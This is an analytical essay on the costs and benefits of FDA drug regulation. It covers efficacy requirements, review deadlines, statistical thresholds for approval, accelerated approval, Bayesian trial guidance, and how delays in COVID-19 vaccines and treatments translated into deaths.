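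Defenders of the law also think that requiring proof encourages better research. Suppose one company spends heavily on a drug that prevents strokes and another sells a cheap drug that does nothing. If doctors can't tell the two apart, the first company struggles to charge more for its product and has little reason to pay for a trial that might show the drug doesn't work. Requiring every company to run trials makes a working drug more valuable to its owner. Peltzman's sales data are weak evidence against this argument. Doctors did not stay more loyal to new drugs once the FDA was certifying them, but drugs also lose sales when something better comes along.

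Diabetes drugs give defenders of stricter regulation a stronger case. For years companies had to show only that a diabetes drug lowered blood sugar. A commenter at Econlib quotes the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who complained in 2012 that this had let the industry avoid finding out whether its drugs prevented heart attacks and deaths. In 2008 the FDA began asking for large trials to rule out harm to the heart. One of them, published in 2015, tested empagliflozin in about 7,000 patients with diabetes and heart disease. Over roughly three years, 8.3 per cent of patients on placebo died, against 5.7 per cent on the drug. The drug's maker was already selling it to lower blood sugar, and might never have learned that it saved lives if the FDA had not asked for such trials.

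Mulligan, a colleague of Philipson's in the first Trump administration, sides with Peltzman. He thinks Peltzman's greatest difficulty was judging how many of the missing drugs would have been useless. He avoids it by studying generics, which copy drugs the FDA has already found effective, so slow approval does not protect patients from ineffective drugs. After the FDA gave generics more priority in 2017, approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Drug prices, which had risen by 3.7 per cent relative to other prices over the previous two years, fell by 1.5 per cent over the next two. Mulligan calculates that patients gained more from this competition than they lost through weaker incentives to invent drugs. He also points out that Peltzman missed a harm of delay, since people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to unproven remedies that the FDA does not control, as some did early in the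 COVID-19 pandemic.

Mulligan makes a good case that some of the FDA's barriers protect nobody, but his results for generics can't show whether companies should have to prove that a new drug works. The 1962 law probably deprived patients of some valuable drugs. Nobody has shown how many lives those drugs would have saved, or how many people the law kept from relying on drugs that did nothing, so the claim that it killed more people than it saved is unproven.

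### A faster review with the same evidence

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 is a cleaner test of the effects of faster review, because companies got an answer sooner but still had to prove safety and efficacy. The act made companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA hired more reviewers and agreed to deadlines.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used the law to test a general method for weighing speed against safety. Philipson and Sun, two of the study's four economists, report that faster review was worth $18 billion to $31 billion, while the loss from less safe drugs was at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the gain is slightly larger than the highest estimate of the loss. At $100,000 per year of life, a common value in health economics, the gain equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years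 and the loss at most 56,000 to 166,000.

These life-years are converted from money, and the gains include the extra profit companies made by selling sooner. The benefit to patients alone would be smaller, and at the pessimistic end of the estimates it might not outweigh the loss. But the estimates of harm are deliberately high, so the law probably saved more life-years than it lost. It did so by adding staff, which supports reviewing finished applications without leaving them in a queue but doesn't show that accepting weaker proof would also save lives.

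### Long trials and early cancer

Regulation can also affect which drugs companies try to develop. An American patent lasts 20 years, and a company usually files for one when it discovers a compound, long before it can sell the drug. Every year of trials therefore uses up a year of protection from competitors. Companies have often had to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time when the patients already have a longer life expectancy.

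*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives two prostate cancer trials as an example. One tested a drug for cancer that had already spread, followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate, followed patients for a median of nine years and took 18 years in all. A company that filed its patent at the start would have had 17 years of protection left after the first trial and two after the second. A company paid for the first trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

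Cancer research from 1973 to 2011 shows the same pattern. The researchers found nearly 12,000 trials open to patients whose cancer had spread, about 10 per cent of whom survive for five years, and just over 6,000 open to patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom do. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancer might simply be a less promising field for research, so the researchers looked for cancers in which long survival did not require a long trial. In leukaemia and other blood cancers, companies could often use a surrogate endpoint, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood, and longer survival was not associated with less research. The researchers also found that long trials deterred private companies considerably more than public funders. This fits their theory that companies avoid long trials because patents run down and managers care too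 much about quick returns, although they could not tell which matters more. All six drugs that had won approval for preventing cancer relied on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials.

They then asked what would have happened if other cancers had attracted research as blood cancers did. They estimate that long trials led to the loss of 890,000 life-years among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, or about eight months for each patient. At $100,000 a life-year, the loss is worth $89 billion. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, according to a passage quoted at Econlib. That is equivalent to 70,000 to 1.7 million life-years. The top of the range is almost 25 times the bottom, so the study is much better evidence that the loss exists than of its size.

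The economist David Henderson argues in the same article that the FDA is to blame because it decides what a trial must measure. One reader objected that the estimate assumes surrogates that predict survival, which somebody has to discover and test, and that the FDA has no budget for that. Another cited an investigation which found that 74 per cent of cancer drugs approved over the previous decade had relied on surrogates, which makes it less likely that the FDA's insistence on survival explains the whole pattern.

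Budish and colleagues also consider remedies that would not change the standard of proof, such as starting the patent clock when a drug goes on sale and paying for long trials with public money. American law already restores up to five years of a patent lost to trials and review, but this only partly makes up for an 18-year trial. Even if companies could sell such a drug from the first day, doctors would still need many years to learn whether it lengthened lives.

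### Where the time goes now

The slow reviews that Peltzman's generation complained about have mostly gone. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* compares review times at five regulators for 241 drugs approved in the United States or Europe between 2014 and 2018. Japan's regulator had the shortest median review, at 9.2 months, followed by the FDA at 9.6, while the European Medicines Agency had the longest, at 14.1. Patients in some countries wait much longer than Americans, mainly because companies apply there later. In Australia, the median application came 18.5 months after the company first applied anywhere for approval of the drug. The American lead was smaller for drugs with a moderate or high benefit, which companies submitted to other regulators sooner.

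The review of a finished application is also a small part of a drug's development. The first three rows below use figures from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA. The trial lengths come from the FDA's guide.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| From asking the FDA for a first meeting to applying to test in people | 380 days on average |
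| FDA's check of the plan | 30 days |
| Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals | Up to 13 months |
| Three phases of trials | 2 to 6½ years |
| FDA's review of the results | 9.6 months (median) |

On these figures, the final review takes 8 to 20 per cent of the total, or less if there are gaps between the trials. Abolishing it would get drugs to patients less than ten months sooner. To save years, reformers would have to shorten the trials or the preparation for them.

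Companies create much of the preparation work themselves. Many are unsure what the FDA requires and send more than it needs, including long-term studies of how the drug keeps and details of factories they have not yet built. HHS admits that the FDA never explained its requirements clearly, and estimates that asking only for information relevant to safety could save 6 to 12 months. Hospitals and their ethics boards add further delay. When a trial without federal funding runs at dozens of hospitals, each may review the same document separately. Recruitment is also slow. More than 70 per cent of cancer patients are willing to join a trial, but fewer than 5 per cent receive treatment in one.

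Other countries start trials sooner. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) compares the 380 days in the United States with 220 in China. HHS reports that a trial can start within 70 days in Australia, where researchers can begin some trials by notifying the regulator. That comparison overstates Australia's advantage, because the 70 days are counted from the final version of the trial plan, while the 380 are counted from the request for a first meeting, when a company may still have months of laboratory work to do. HHS also concedes that some of China's fastest trials involve compromises on oversight and quality.

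HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer in June 2026, and the pilot for early research that Wu reported opened on 15 September. Universities, hospitals and research contractors will help companies prepare their applications and check the animal data, manufacturing and trial plan. The FDA will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole application, and will still make the final decision. The department hopes the wider programme could halve the length of American trials, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). That is ambitious, because most of a trial is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see what happens to them. In Bilodeau's *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026), Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of a company that uses AI to plan trials, says that faster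 regulation does not make the science succeed and that companies often design their trials badly.

The FDA is trying to do all this with too few people. It had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after layoffs and early retirements the year before, and drug developers were finding it harder to deal with the agency (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also lacks a permanent commissioner. President Trump withdrew his nominee that month (Shutt, 2026, *FDA will have to wait for a permanent commissioner*), and some analysts now expect an acting commissioner to run the agency for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). Losing reviewers could lead to more deaths now, even with the same standard of proof, if hiring them saved lives after 1992.

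A shortage of staff can also make approvals less safe. The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further, and it needs staff to check that the company does. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found hundreds of these studies behind schedule.

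## How strict should the test for a new treatment be?

Late follow-up studies matter more when the FDA approves drugs on incomplete evidence, as it now often does. How much evidence it should demand before approval depends partly on the disease. Someone with a few months to live loses less by trying a useless drug than someone with mild arthritis does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) quantified this idea in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

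### Weighing the two errors

A trial compares patients who get a drug with patients who don't. Patients on a useless drug sometimes do better by luck, so a regulator asks for a difference that luck would rarely produce. The *threshold*, usually 2.5 per cent, is the largest acceptable chance of approving a useless drug. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that this convention came to medicine from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product by mistake does much less harm than rejecting a good cancer drug.

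The best threshold is the one at which the expected loss from false approvals and false rejections together is lowest:

*expected loss = (chance the drug is useless × threshold × cost of false approval) + (chance it works × chance of missing it × cost of false rejection)*

Suppose half of the drugs in late trials work. If regulators approve a useless drug, its side effects take 100 life-years from patients, and if they reject a good one, patients lose 1,000 life-years. Each trial is large enough that a good drug has an 80 per cent chance of passing at the usual threshold. The losses below are in life-years per drug tested.

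| Threshold | Chance of missing a good drug | Loss from useless drugs | Loss from missed drugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 1.3 | 100 | 101.3 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 5 | 32.1 | 37.1 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 10 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 28% | 1.3% | 14 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| 50% | 0.3% | 25 | 1.3 | 26.3 |

Total harm is lowest with a threshold of about 28 per cent, and the usual threshold leads to almost five times as much. If the sizes of the two harms were swapped, the best threshold would be about 1.3 per cent, and the regulator would have to accept missing more than a quarter of good drugs.

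Montazerhodjat and Lo also count harm during the trial. Some patients in it may be taking a useless drug with side effects, and each extra patient recruited delays a good drug for everyone else. They therefore choose the threshold and the size of the trial together. They score the severity of each disease from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data from 2010 on deaths and disability, and use that score as the harm per patient of rejecting a good drug. For the harm of approving a useless one, they use 0.07, the equivalent score for the adverse effects of medical treatment in general. They assume that half of drugs work.

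| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Leukaemia | 0.21 | 6.4% | 1,724 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

They did this for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. The usual 2.5 per cent was too strict for 20 of them and too lax for the other five: diabetes, breast cancer, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive lung disease. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reaches the same conclusion, with ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

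In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), Tabarrok, the economist who wrote of the invisible graveyard, welcomed the 2015 result as support for his view that an over-cautious FDA is killing people. But the result is mainly an argument against rejecting drugs that narrowly fail, and the model does not favour quick trials. An ordinary trial at the 2.5 per cent threshold needs 1,345 patients in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the same effect. The model recommends a larger trial for 22 of the 25 diseases, because missing a good drug does so much harm that the best trial has about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Even for pancreatic cancer, the recommended trial is only a quarter smaller than the ordinary one, and it would still need one in 11 of all Americans with the disease.

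### How firm is the 27.9 per cent?

The model sets the loss from missing a good drug equal to the severity of the disease, which treats every good drug as a cure. A patient with pancreatic cancer who misses one is counted as losing 0.71, the whole burden of the disease, although the trial in the model is designed to detect quite a small effect. If a good drug removed only a tenth of that burden, the best threshold under the same equations would be about 3.6 per cent.

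The assumption that half of drugs work also matters, since only 25 to 30 per cent get through Phase 3. If 30 per cent worked and nothing else changed, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would be about 11 per cent. If each effective drug also removed only a tenth of the disease's burden, the best threshold would be 2.3 per cent, slightly stricter than the usual test. That tenth is only an illustration, and some drugs do far more. Deadlier diseases still deserve a looser test than milder ones under any of these assumptions, but the FDA can't use the model to decide how much looser.

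A looser threshold would also encourage companies to test more weak drugs. Suppose a late trial costs $50 million and an approved drug earns $1 billion. At a threshold of 2.5 per cent, a company testing a useless drug can expect to earn $25 million, which is less than the trial costs. At 27.9 per cent, it can expect $279 million. The model omits this incentive because it takes the supply of drugs as fixed. If half of the drugs tested work, about 22 per cent of those approved at the looser threshold would be useless. If weak candidates came to outnumber good ones by nine to one, that share would rise to 72 per cent.

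Tabarrok thinks the fixed supply biases the result in the other direction. He argues, in a passage HeadSalon printed with a Chinese translation, that large trials are expensive, so a conservative FDA reduces the number of new drugs companies develop. He is probably right that cheaper trials would produce more good drugs, but they would also produce more bad ones, and nobody has measured the balance at a threshold near 28 per cent.

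The model also leaves out what happens after approval. Once a drug is on sale, patients can get it without joining a trial and risking a placebo, so it becomes harder to find out whether it works. Insurers and taxpayers spend money on it that could have bought treatments known to help. If one approved drug in five did nothing, doctors and patients would have less reason to trust the FDA's approval of the other four.

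Lo appeals to the patients' own choice in reply. He says that a higher risk of false positives might be "a perfectly acceptable trade" for terminal patients with no existing therapy, in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), which describes a later study that applied the method to ten cancer trials. The FDA already makes such trades informally. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it accepts a greater risk that a drug will fail when patients have run out of treatments, but finds these decisions hard to defend because the rules seem to change from case to case. An explicit calculation would at least let critics see which assumption they disagree with.

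### Rushed decisions

The deadlines that Congress attached to user fees in 1992 let researchers study what happens when reviewers hurry. The FDA agreed to decide 90% of applications on time, at first within 12 months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one, and risked losing the fees if it was late. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadline. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and its chances fell steeply after the deadline.

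They then looked at what became of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

The FDA has disputed this work from the start. Carpenter published an earlier version in 2008, and the agency found that he had missed several black-box warnings. He replied that the FDA's own records had missed some too. After his corrections, 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs had run into serious safety problems, against 5 per cent of 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). That is about 13 drugs against 11, so reclassifying a handful of them could change the result. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli,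 in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected errors in the 2012 data and allowed for other differences between the drugs. They found that the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. (Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA.)

One innocent explanation is that reviewers finish the easy applications early and are still working on the risky ones when the deadline arrives. End-of-year approvals provide a partial test of this. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, and found that 18.6 per cent fell in December, when an even spread would give about 8 per cent. In American data from 1980 to 2016, end-of-year approvals were associated with twice as many adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA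 rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. Cohen and colleagues think officials rush to finish work before holidays and review less carefully. Risky drugs could explain this pattern only if reviewers also tended to leave them until December.

Hurrying at the end of a review probably does some harm, though how much is uncertain. This is compatible with the finding that user fees saved more life-years than were lost, because the fees also paid for more reviewers.

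### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx was one of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, CTV News reported. Its maker, Merck, began selling it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

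A few more weeks of review would probably not have prevented this. The evidence came from a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients that Merck ran to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It was, but 0.4 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. Merck reported the results in 2000 and argued that naproxen must be protecting the heart. The FDA did not get the heart risk onto the label until 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug only after a trial against placebo had shown that Vioxx itself raised the risk.

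If the FDA had waited another year to approve Vioxx, it would have seen evidence of the heart attacks before deciding. Most arthritis patients would have lost little by waiting, since they could take naproxen or ibuprofen. Vioxx is therefore a good argument for large safety trials of drugs for conditions that rarely kill. It is less relevant to how strict the test of efficacy should be, because Vioxx did relieve pain and would have passed even the strictest test. Much of the harm also came after 2000, when the FDA and Merck had the warning but were slow to act.

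### Approving first and confirming later

*Accelerated approval* is meant to shorten the wait for people with serious diseases. The FDA approves a drug because it improves a surrogate endpoint, and the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. The method began with AIDS. In 1991 the FDA approved didanosine because it raised patients' counts of the white blood cells that HIV destroys. Two larger trials already under way confirmed the benefit in less than a year (Lupkin, 2023, *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track*).

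Later companies were much slower. Lupkin analysed 30 years of records for the American broadcaster NPR and found that 42 per cent of the outstanding confirmatory trials (50 trials) had started more than a year after approval or not started at all. Four had still not started after more than ten years. Almost half of all accelerated approvals had become regular ones, and the FDA had withdrawn 9 per cent, after more than seven years on average. An FDA official told her that only about 10 per cent were still waiting for evidence after five years. Even so, a company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales.

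Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. The trial meant to confirm its benefit finished in 2018, two years late, and found that the drug did not reduce premature births. The FDA's drug centre recommended withdrawal in 2020, but the company refused, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. For 12 years pregnant women took a drug that probably did nothing for them, and almost half of that time was after the trial had finished.

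Refusing accelerated approval can also harm patients. In 2010 the FDA turned down Kadcyla, a drug for advanced breast cancer. Lorraine McCartin, who was running out of treatments, travelled from New England to Virginia to get it under a scheme for unapproved drugs. By the time of Lupkin's report, she had been free of cancer for a decade. One recovery proves little, but in a later trial Kadcyla patients lived about six months longer than patients on the existing treatment, and the FDA approved it in 2013. Women who could not make that journey had to go without an effective drug for more than two years.

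The value of accelerated approval therefore depends heavily on the surrogate. White blood cell counts turned out to be a good guide in AIDS, but tumour shrinkage is often a poor one in cancer. ProPublica reported in 2018 that the FDA had approved Folotyn, a drug for a rare blood cancer, on the basis of a trial with no comparison group. Tumours shrank in 29 of 107 patients, but the shrinkage lasted more than 14 weeks in only 13, and 44 per cent of the patients had serious side effects. A seven-week course cost more than $92,000. The FDA also approved Exondys 51, for a muscle-wasting disease in boys, after a trial that compared it with placebo in only 12 patients. Boys given the drug made slightly more of a muscle protein they lacked, but the company had not shown that this helped them walk.

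A law passed in 2022 should make the confirming trials faster, since it includes requirements for them to be under way when the FDA grants accelerated approval. But the FDA can also give a drug regular approval based on a surrogate, without any promise of a further trial, and making accelerated approval stricter would not affect those approvals. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a 2026 study in *JAMA* which found that most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate.

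### From three trials to one

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argued that the FDA worries far too much about false approval compared with false rejection. The agency's recent record fits that description less well. According to ProPublica, its drug centre turned down 59 per cent of applications in 2010 but only 20 per cent in 2017. Kaplan found, in the review of novel drugs mentioned earlier, that the amount of evidence behind each approval also fell.

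| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of trials behind an approval | 3.41 | 1.39 |
| Approvals resting on three or more trials | 59.1% | 5.6% |

By 2024 a single trial supported 69 per cent of approvals. The change had begun by 2017, when 19 of the 46 approved drugs relied on one trial, according to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (Kaplan, Koong and Irvin, 2023). In 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the agency's leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial was the new default.

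Requiring one trial instead of two makes a useless drug 40 times as likely to pass. Suppose only one in ten of the drugs tested works, and a working drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial. Then 20 per cent of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless, compared with fewer than 1 per cent after two. Montazerhodjat and Lo would recommend a standard less strict than two trials for all 25 diseases they studied, but stricter than one trial for diabetes and breast cancer.

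A single large trial with an overwhelming result can protect against luck as well as two ordinary ones. But a second trial also protects against mistakes in how researchers designed or ran the first. Nuplazid, a drug for hallucinations in Parkinson's disease, failed to beat placebo in an earlier trial, and its maker blamed an unusually large improvement among the placebo patients. The FDA let the company change the scale for measuring symptoms and agreed to accept one successful trial. The drug then showed a small benefit in a trial of 199 patients. The FDA's own medical reviewer calculated that of every 91 people treated, seven would get the full benefit and five would suffer serious harm, including one death. He recommended rejection, but his superiors overruled him because patients had no approved alternative.

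Kaplan does not claim that the thinner evidence has put patients at greater risk. Recently approved drugs have not been on sale long enough to tell, and the trend may partly reflect more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, where large trials are hard to run. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* compared approvals from the mid-1990s, 2005 to 2007, and 2015 to 2017, and found that trials got longer even as they became fewer and less rigorous. The evidence does not yet show that the FDA has become dangerously lax. But the agency mostly no longer follows the old two-trial rule, so estimates of deaths from delay that assume it are out of date.

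### Using earlier evidence

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and vaccines. A *Bayesian* analysis combines the results of a new trial with a *prior*, which summarizes what earlier evidence suggests about the treatment. A conventional analysis uses only the results of the new trial.

Suppose a drug has improved adults' symptoms by 10 points on some scale, and a small trial in children finds an improvement of 8 points, with a standard error of 5. Taken alone, the children's trial leaves a 5 to 6 per cent chance that the drug does not help them, which is too high to pass the usual test. If statisticians also count the adult result, but give it only as much weight as another trial of that size in children, the estimate becomes 9 points and the chance that the drug does not help falls to about 0.5 per cent, low enough to pass without a second trial in children.

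The same calculation can make a weak drug look effective. If the children's trial had found an improvement of only 3 points, that evidence alone would leave about a 27 per cent chance that the drug did not help them. Adding the adult data lowers that chance to 3 per cent, but nearly all the evidence for the drug then comes from adults. If children respond differently, the analysis will be wrong despite its apparent certainty.

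Witold Więcek, a statistician, explained in a blog post that five of the six uses the guidance lists involve borrowing of this kind, across age groups, diseases or phases of testing. The guidance also allows a company and the FDA to agree on a test that weighs the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. This is Montazerhodjat and Lo's idea, but it gets a single paragraph, and Więcek found it hard to imagine anyone building a trial around it. The guidance is not binding. A reader of his post added that the European regulator still wants special justification for Bayesian methods and does not expect to finish its own paper until June 2028.

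Więcek and two colleagues also examined the guidance in *JAMA* (Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, 2026, *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*). They regard it as a major break with the past that the FDA no longer insists on a fixed limit for a trial's risk of false approval when the prior contains substantial information. They see the logic of this, since the limit assumes the drug has no effect, and earlier evidence may already contradict that assumption. But they worry that companies will choose favourable priors. They want the prior stated openly, the criteria for success agreed in advance, and the analysis presented so that a reviewer can see how much the prior changed the result.

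A good prior can also make a trial harder to pass. In *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) argue that researchers know before a trial starts that most treatment effects are small, and they object to default priors that ignore this. A prior weighted toward small effects would lower the estimate when a small trial gives a surprisingly large result, which is often partly luck.

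### Which changes really save time?

Some reforms get drugs to patients sooner because the FDA accepts more doubt. Others get the same certainty from fewer patients or less waiting.

| Change | Where the time is saved | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold for deadly diseases | Fewer failed drugs go back for another trial | Lower, on purpose |
| One trial instead of two | No second trial | Lower, unless the one trial is large and its result very clear |
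| Surrogate endpoint | Results come earlier | Lower, unless other trials have tied the surrogate to survival |
| Borrowing from earlier trials | Fewer new patients | Similar if the earlier patients are comparable, otherwise lower |
| Planned early looks at the results | The trial stops once the answer is clear | The same, if the rules allow for repeated looks |
| One placebo group shared by several drugs | Fewer patients on placebo | The same |
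| Reviewing each part as it arrives | Less waiting | The same |

Each time researchers check a trial's results before it ends, a useless drug has another chance to pass by luck. If they check five times and stop as soon as the result passes the 2.5 per cent threshold, they will pass a useless drug about 7 per cent of the time. Statisticians therefore demand a much clearer result at the early checks. Trials designed this way can stop early, as the American trial of propranolol did in 1981, without weakening the proof.

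Accepting more doubt about whether a drug works is sometimes right, and for pancreatic cancer it probably is. The harm from approving a useless drug depends on how long it stays on the market. That may be only a year or two if the confirmatory trial has already recruited its patients when the FDA approves the drug, but it may be a decade if the company has yet to start the trial.

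## What did delay cost for COVID-19 vaccines, malaria vaccines and Golden Rice?

In the autumn of 2020, COVID-19 was killing thousands of Americans a week, and the FDA had to decide how much uncertainty about the vaccines to accept. It wanted companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the second dose before applying for emergency authorisation, which allows the use of a product without a full licence. Critics have blamed that rule for many deaths. The first malaria vaccine and Golden Rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A, took much longer to reach people, and regulators caused only part of the delay.

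The virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days later and had made a first batch for trials by 7 February, according to Mulligan. But the vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech reached the public first. Most of the dates below are from the Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023).

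| Step for the Pfizer vaccine | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequence published | 11 January 2020 | |
| First volunteers injected | 23 April | 103 |
| Large trial begins | 27 July | 95 |
| First results | 9 November | 105 |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 11 |
| British authorisation | 2 December | 12 |
| First dose outside a trial, in Britain | 8 December | 6 |
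| American authorisation | 11 December | 3 |

The first authorised dose came 332 days after the virus's sequence was published. By 7 February, Moderna had made a vaccine that later proved to work, but it had only enough for a small trial, and nobody knew the right dose or whether it protected anyone, so we can't attribute every death after that date to delay.

### The last few weeks

The economist Garett Jones suggested that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives. The journalist Brendan Borrell examined this claim for *The Atlantic*. Pfizer had originally planned to consider applying for authorization once 32 people in its trial had caught COVID-19, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022). It waited until there were 94 cases, and then another 11 days for the safety data.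 In an extract in Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines* (2022), Borrell argues that the figure of 100,000 assumes a delay of six to eight weeks, while the FDA's rule delayed the vaccine by two or three weeks at most. Without the rule, vaccination might have begun in the third week of November.

Doses would also have been scarce. Pfizer's chief executive expected to have hundreds of thousands in October and a few million in November, but production then fell behind. Borrell thinks the first doses would have had to go mainly to the 1.4 million elderly people in nursing homes, about 5,000 of whom were dying of COVID-19 each week in early December. Claus Kadelka, a mathematician at Iowa State University, told Borrell that an earlier rollout in nursing homes alone would have saved 6,000 to 10,000 lives, as Ceonzo reports in *The FDA’s Invisible Graveyard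 During the Pandemic*.

That estimate holds up well. Bjoerkheim and Tabarrok (2022), in *Covid in the Nursing Homes*, calculate that starting five weeks earlier would have saved about 14,000 residents, or 2,800 for each week. Two or three weeks at that rate comes to between 5,600 and 8,400. (They put the gain from starting ten weeks earlier at 40,000.)

Applying after 32 cases would have carried little risk that the vaccine didn't work. If a vaccine prevents 95 per cent of cases, about 30 of the 32 would be in the placebo group, and a useless vaccine would produce a split that lopsided about once in eight million trials. The main risks would have been to safety, because fewer people would have completed two months of follow-up for serious reactions, and to public trust, because the maker would have applied for authorisation just before a presidential election.

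Nursing-home residents could have taken that gamble without everyone else having to. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, wanted doctors to be able to offer them the vaccine on compassionate grounds before the trials ended. Marginal Revolution's *The Birx Plan for Early Vaccination of the Nursing Homes* (2022) notes that the idea did not depend on hindsight. According to Borrell, Birx asked the head of the FDA and Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply. Residents should have had the choice, because they were dying at a rate of one in 280 a week.

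Ceonzo makes a similar complaint about Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill. Pfizer reported in November 2021 that the pill cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89 per cent in high-risk patients, and the FDA authorised it almost seven weeks later. Ceonzo thinks the wait probably led to thousands of deaths, but the limit is nearer about 750, because only 65,000 courses were ready and a little over 1 per cent of the untreated patients in the trial died.

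### What was a month of vaccination worth?

Estimates for the whole world are far less certain. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, fitted an epidemic model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the first year based on official death counts, and 19.8 million based on *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated 2.5 million through 2024, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million, as reported in Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* reports a third estimate, which covers 141 countries.

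A rough cost for a month's delay everywhere is the average number of deaths that a month of vaccination prevented.

| Estimate | Deaths averted | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | 19.8 million in 12 months | 1.65 million |
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | 14.4 million in 12 months | 1.2 million |
| Study reported by CIDRAP | 2.4 million in 8 months | 300,000 |
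| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2.5 million in about 4 years | 50,000, or 210,000 if all fell in the first year |

Even on the assumption most favourable to speed, a month's delay leads to six to eight times as many deaths by Watson's figures as by Ioannidis's. The estimates depend heavily on what people would have done without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assume that the virus would have had the same opportunities to spread as it did in 2021, when many governments lifted restrictions because their populations were vaccinated. They acknowledge this, and made no adjustment because nobody can predict how governments would have responded. Many people would surely have stayed at home for longer, so their estimate of 19.8 million lives saved is probably too high. Ioannidis called the early estimates "2021 speculations" in EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, but his own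 upper bound is almost three times his lower bound. The nursing-home estimates are more reliable because they start from residents who actually died over a few weeks.

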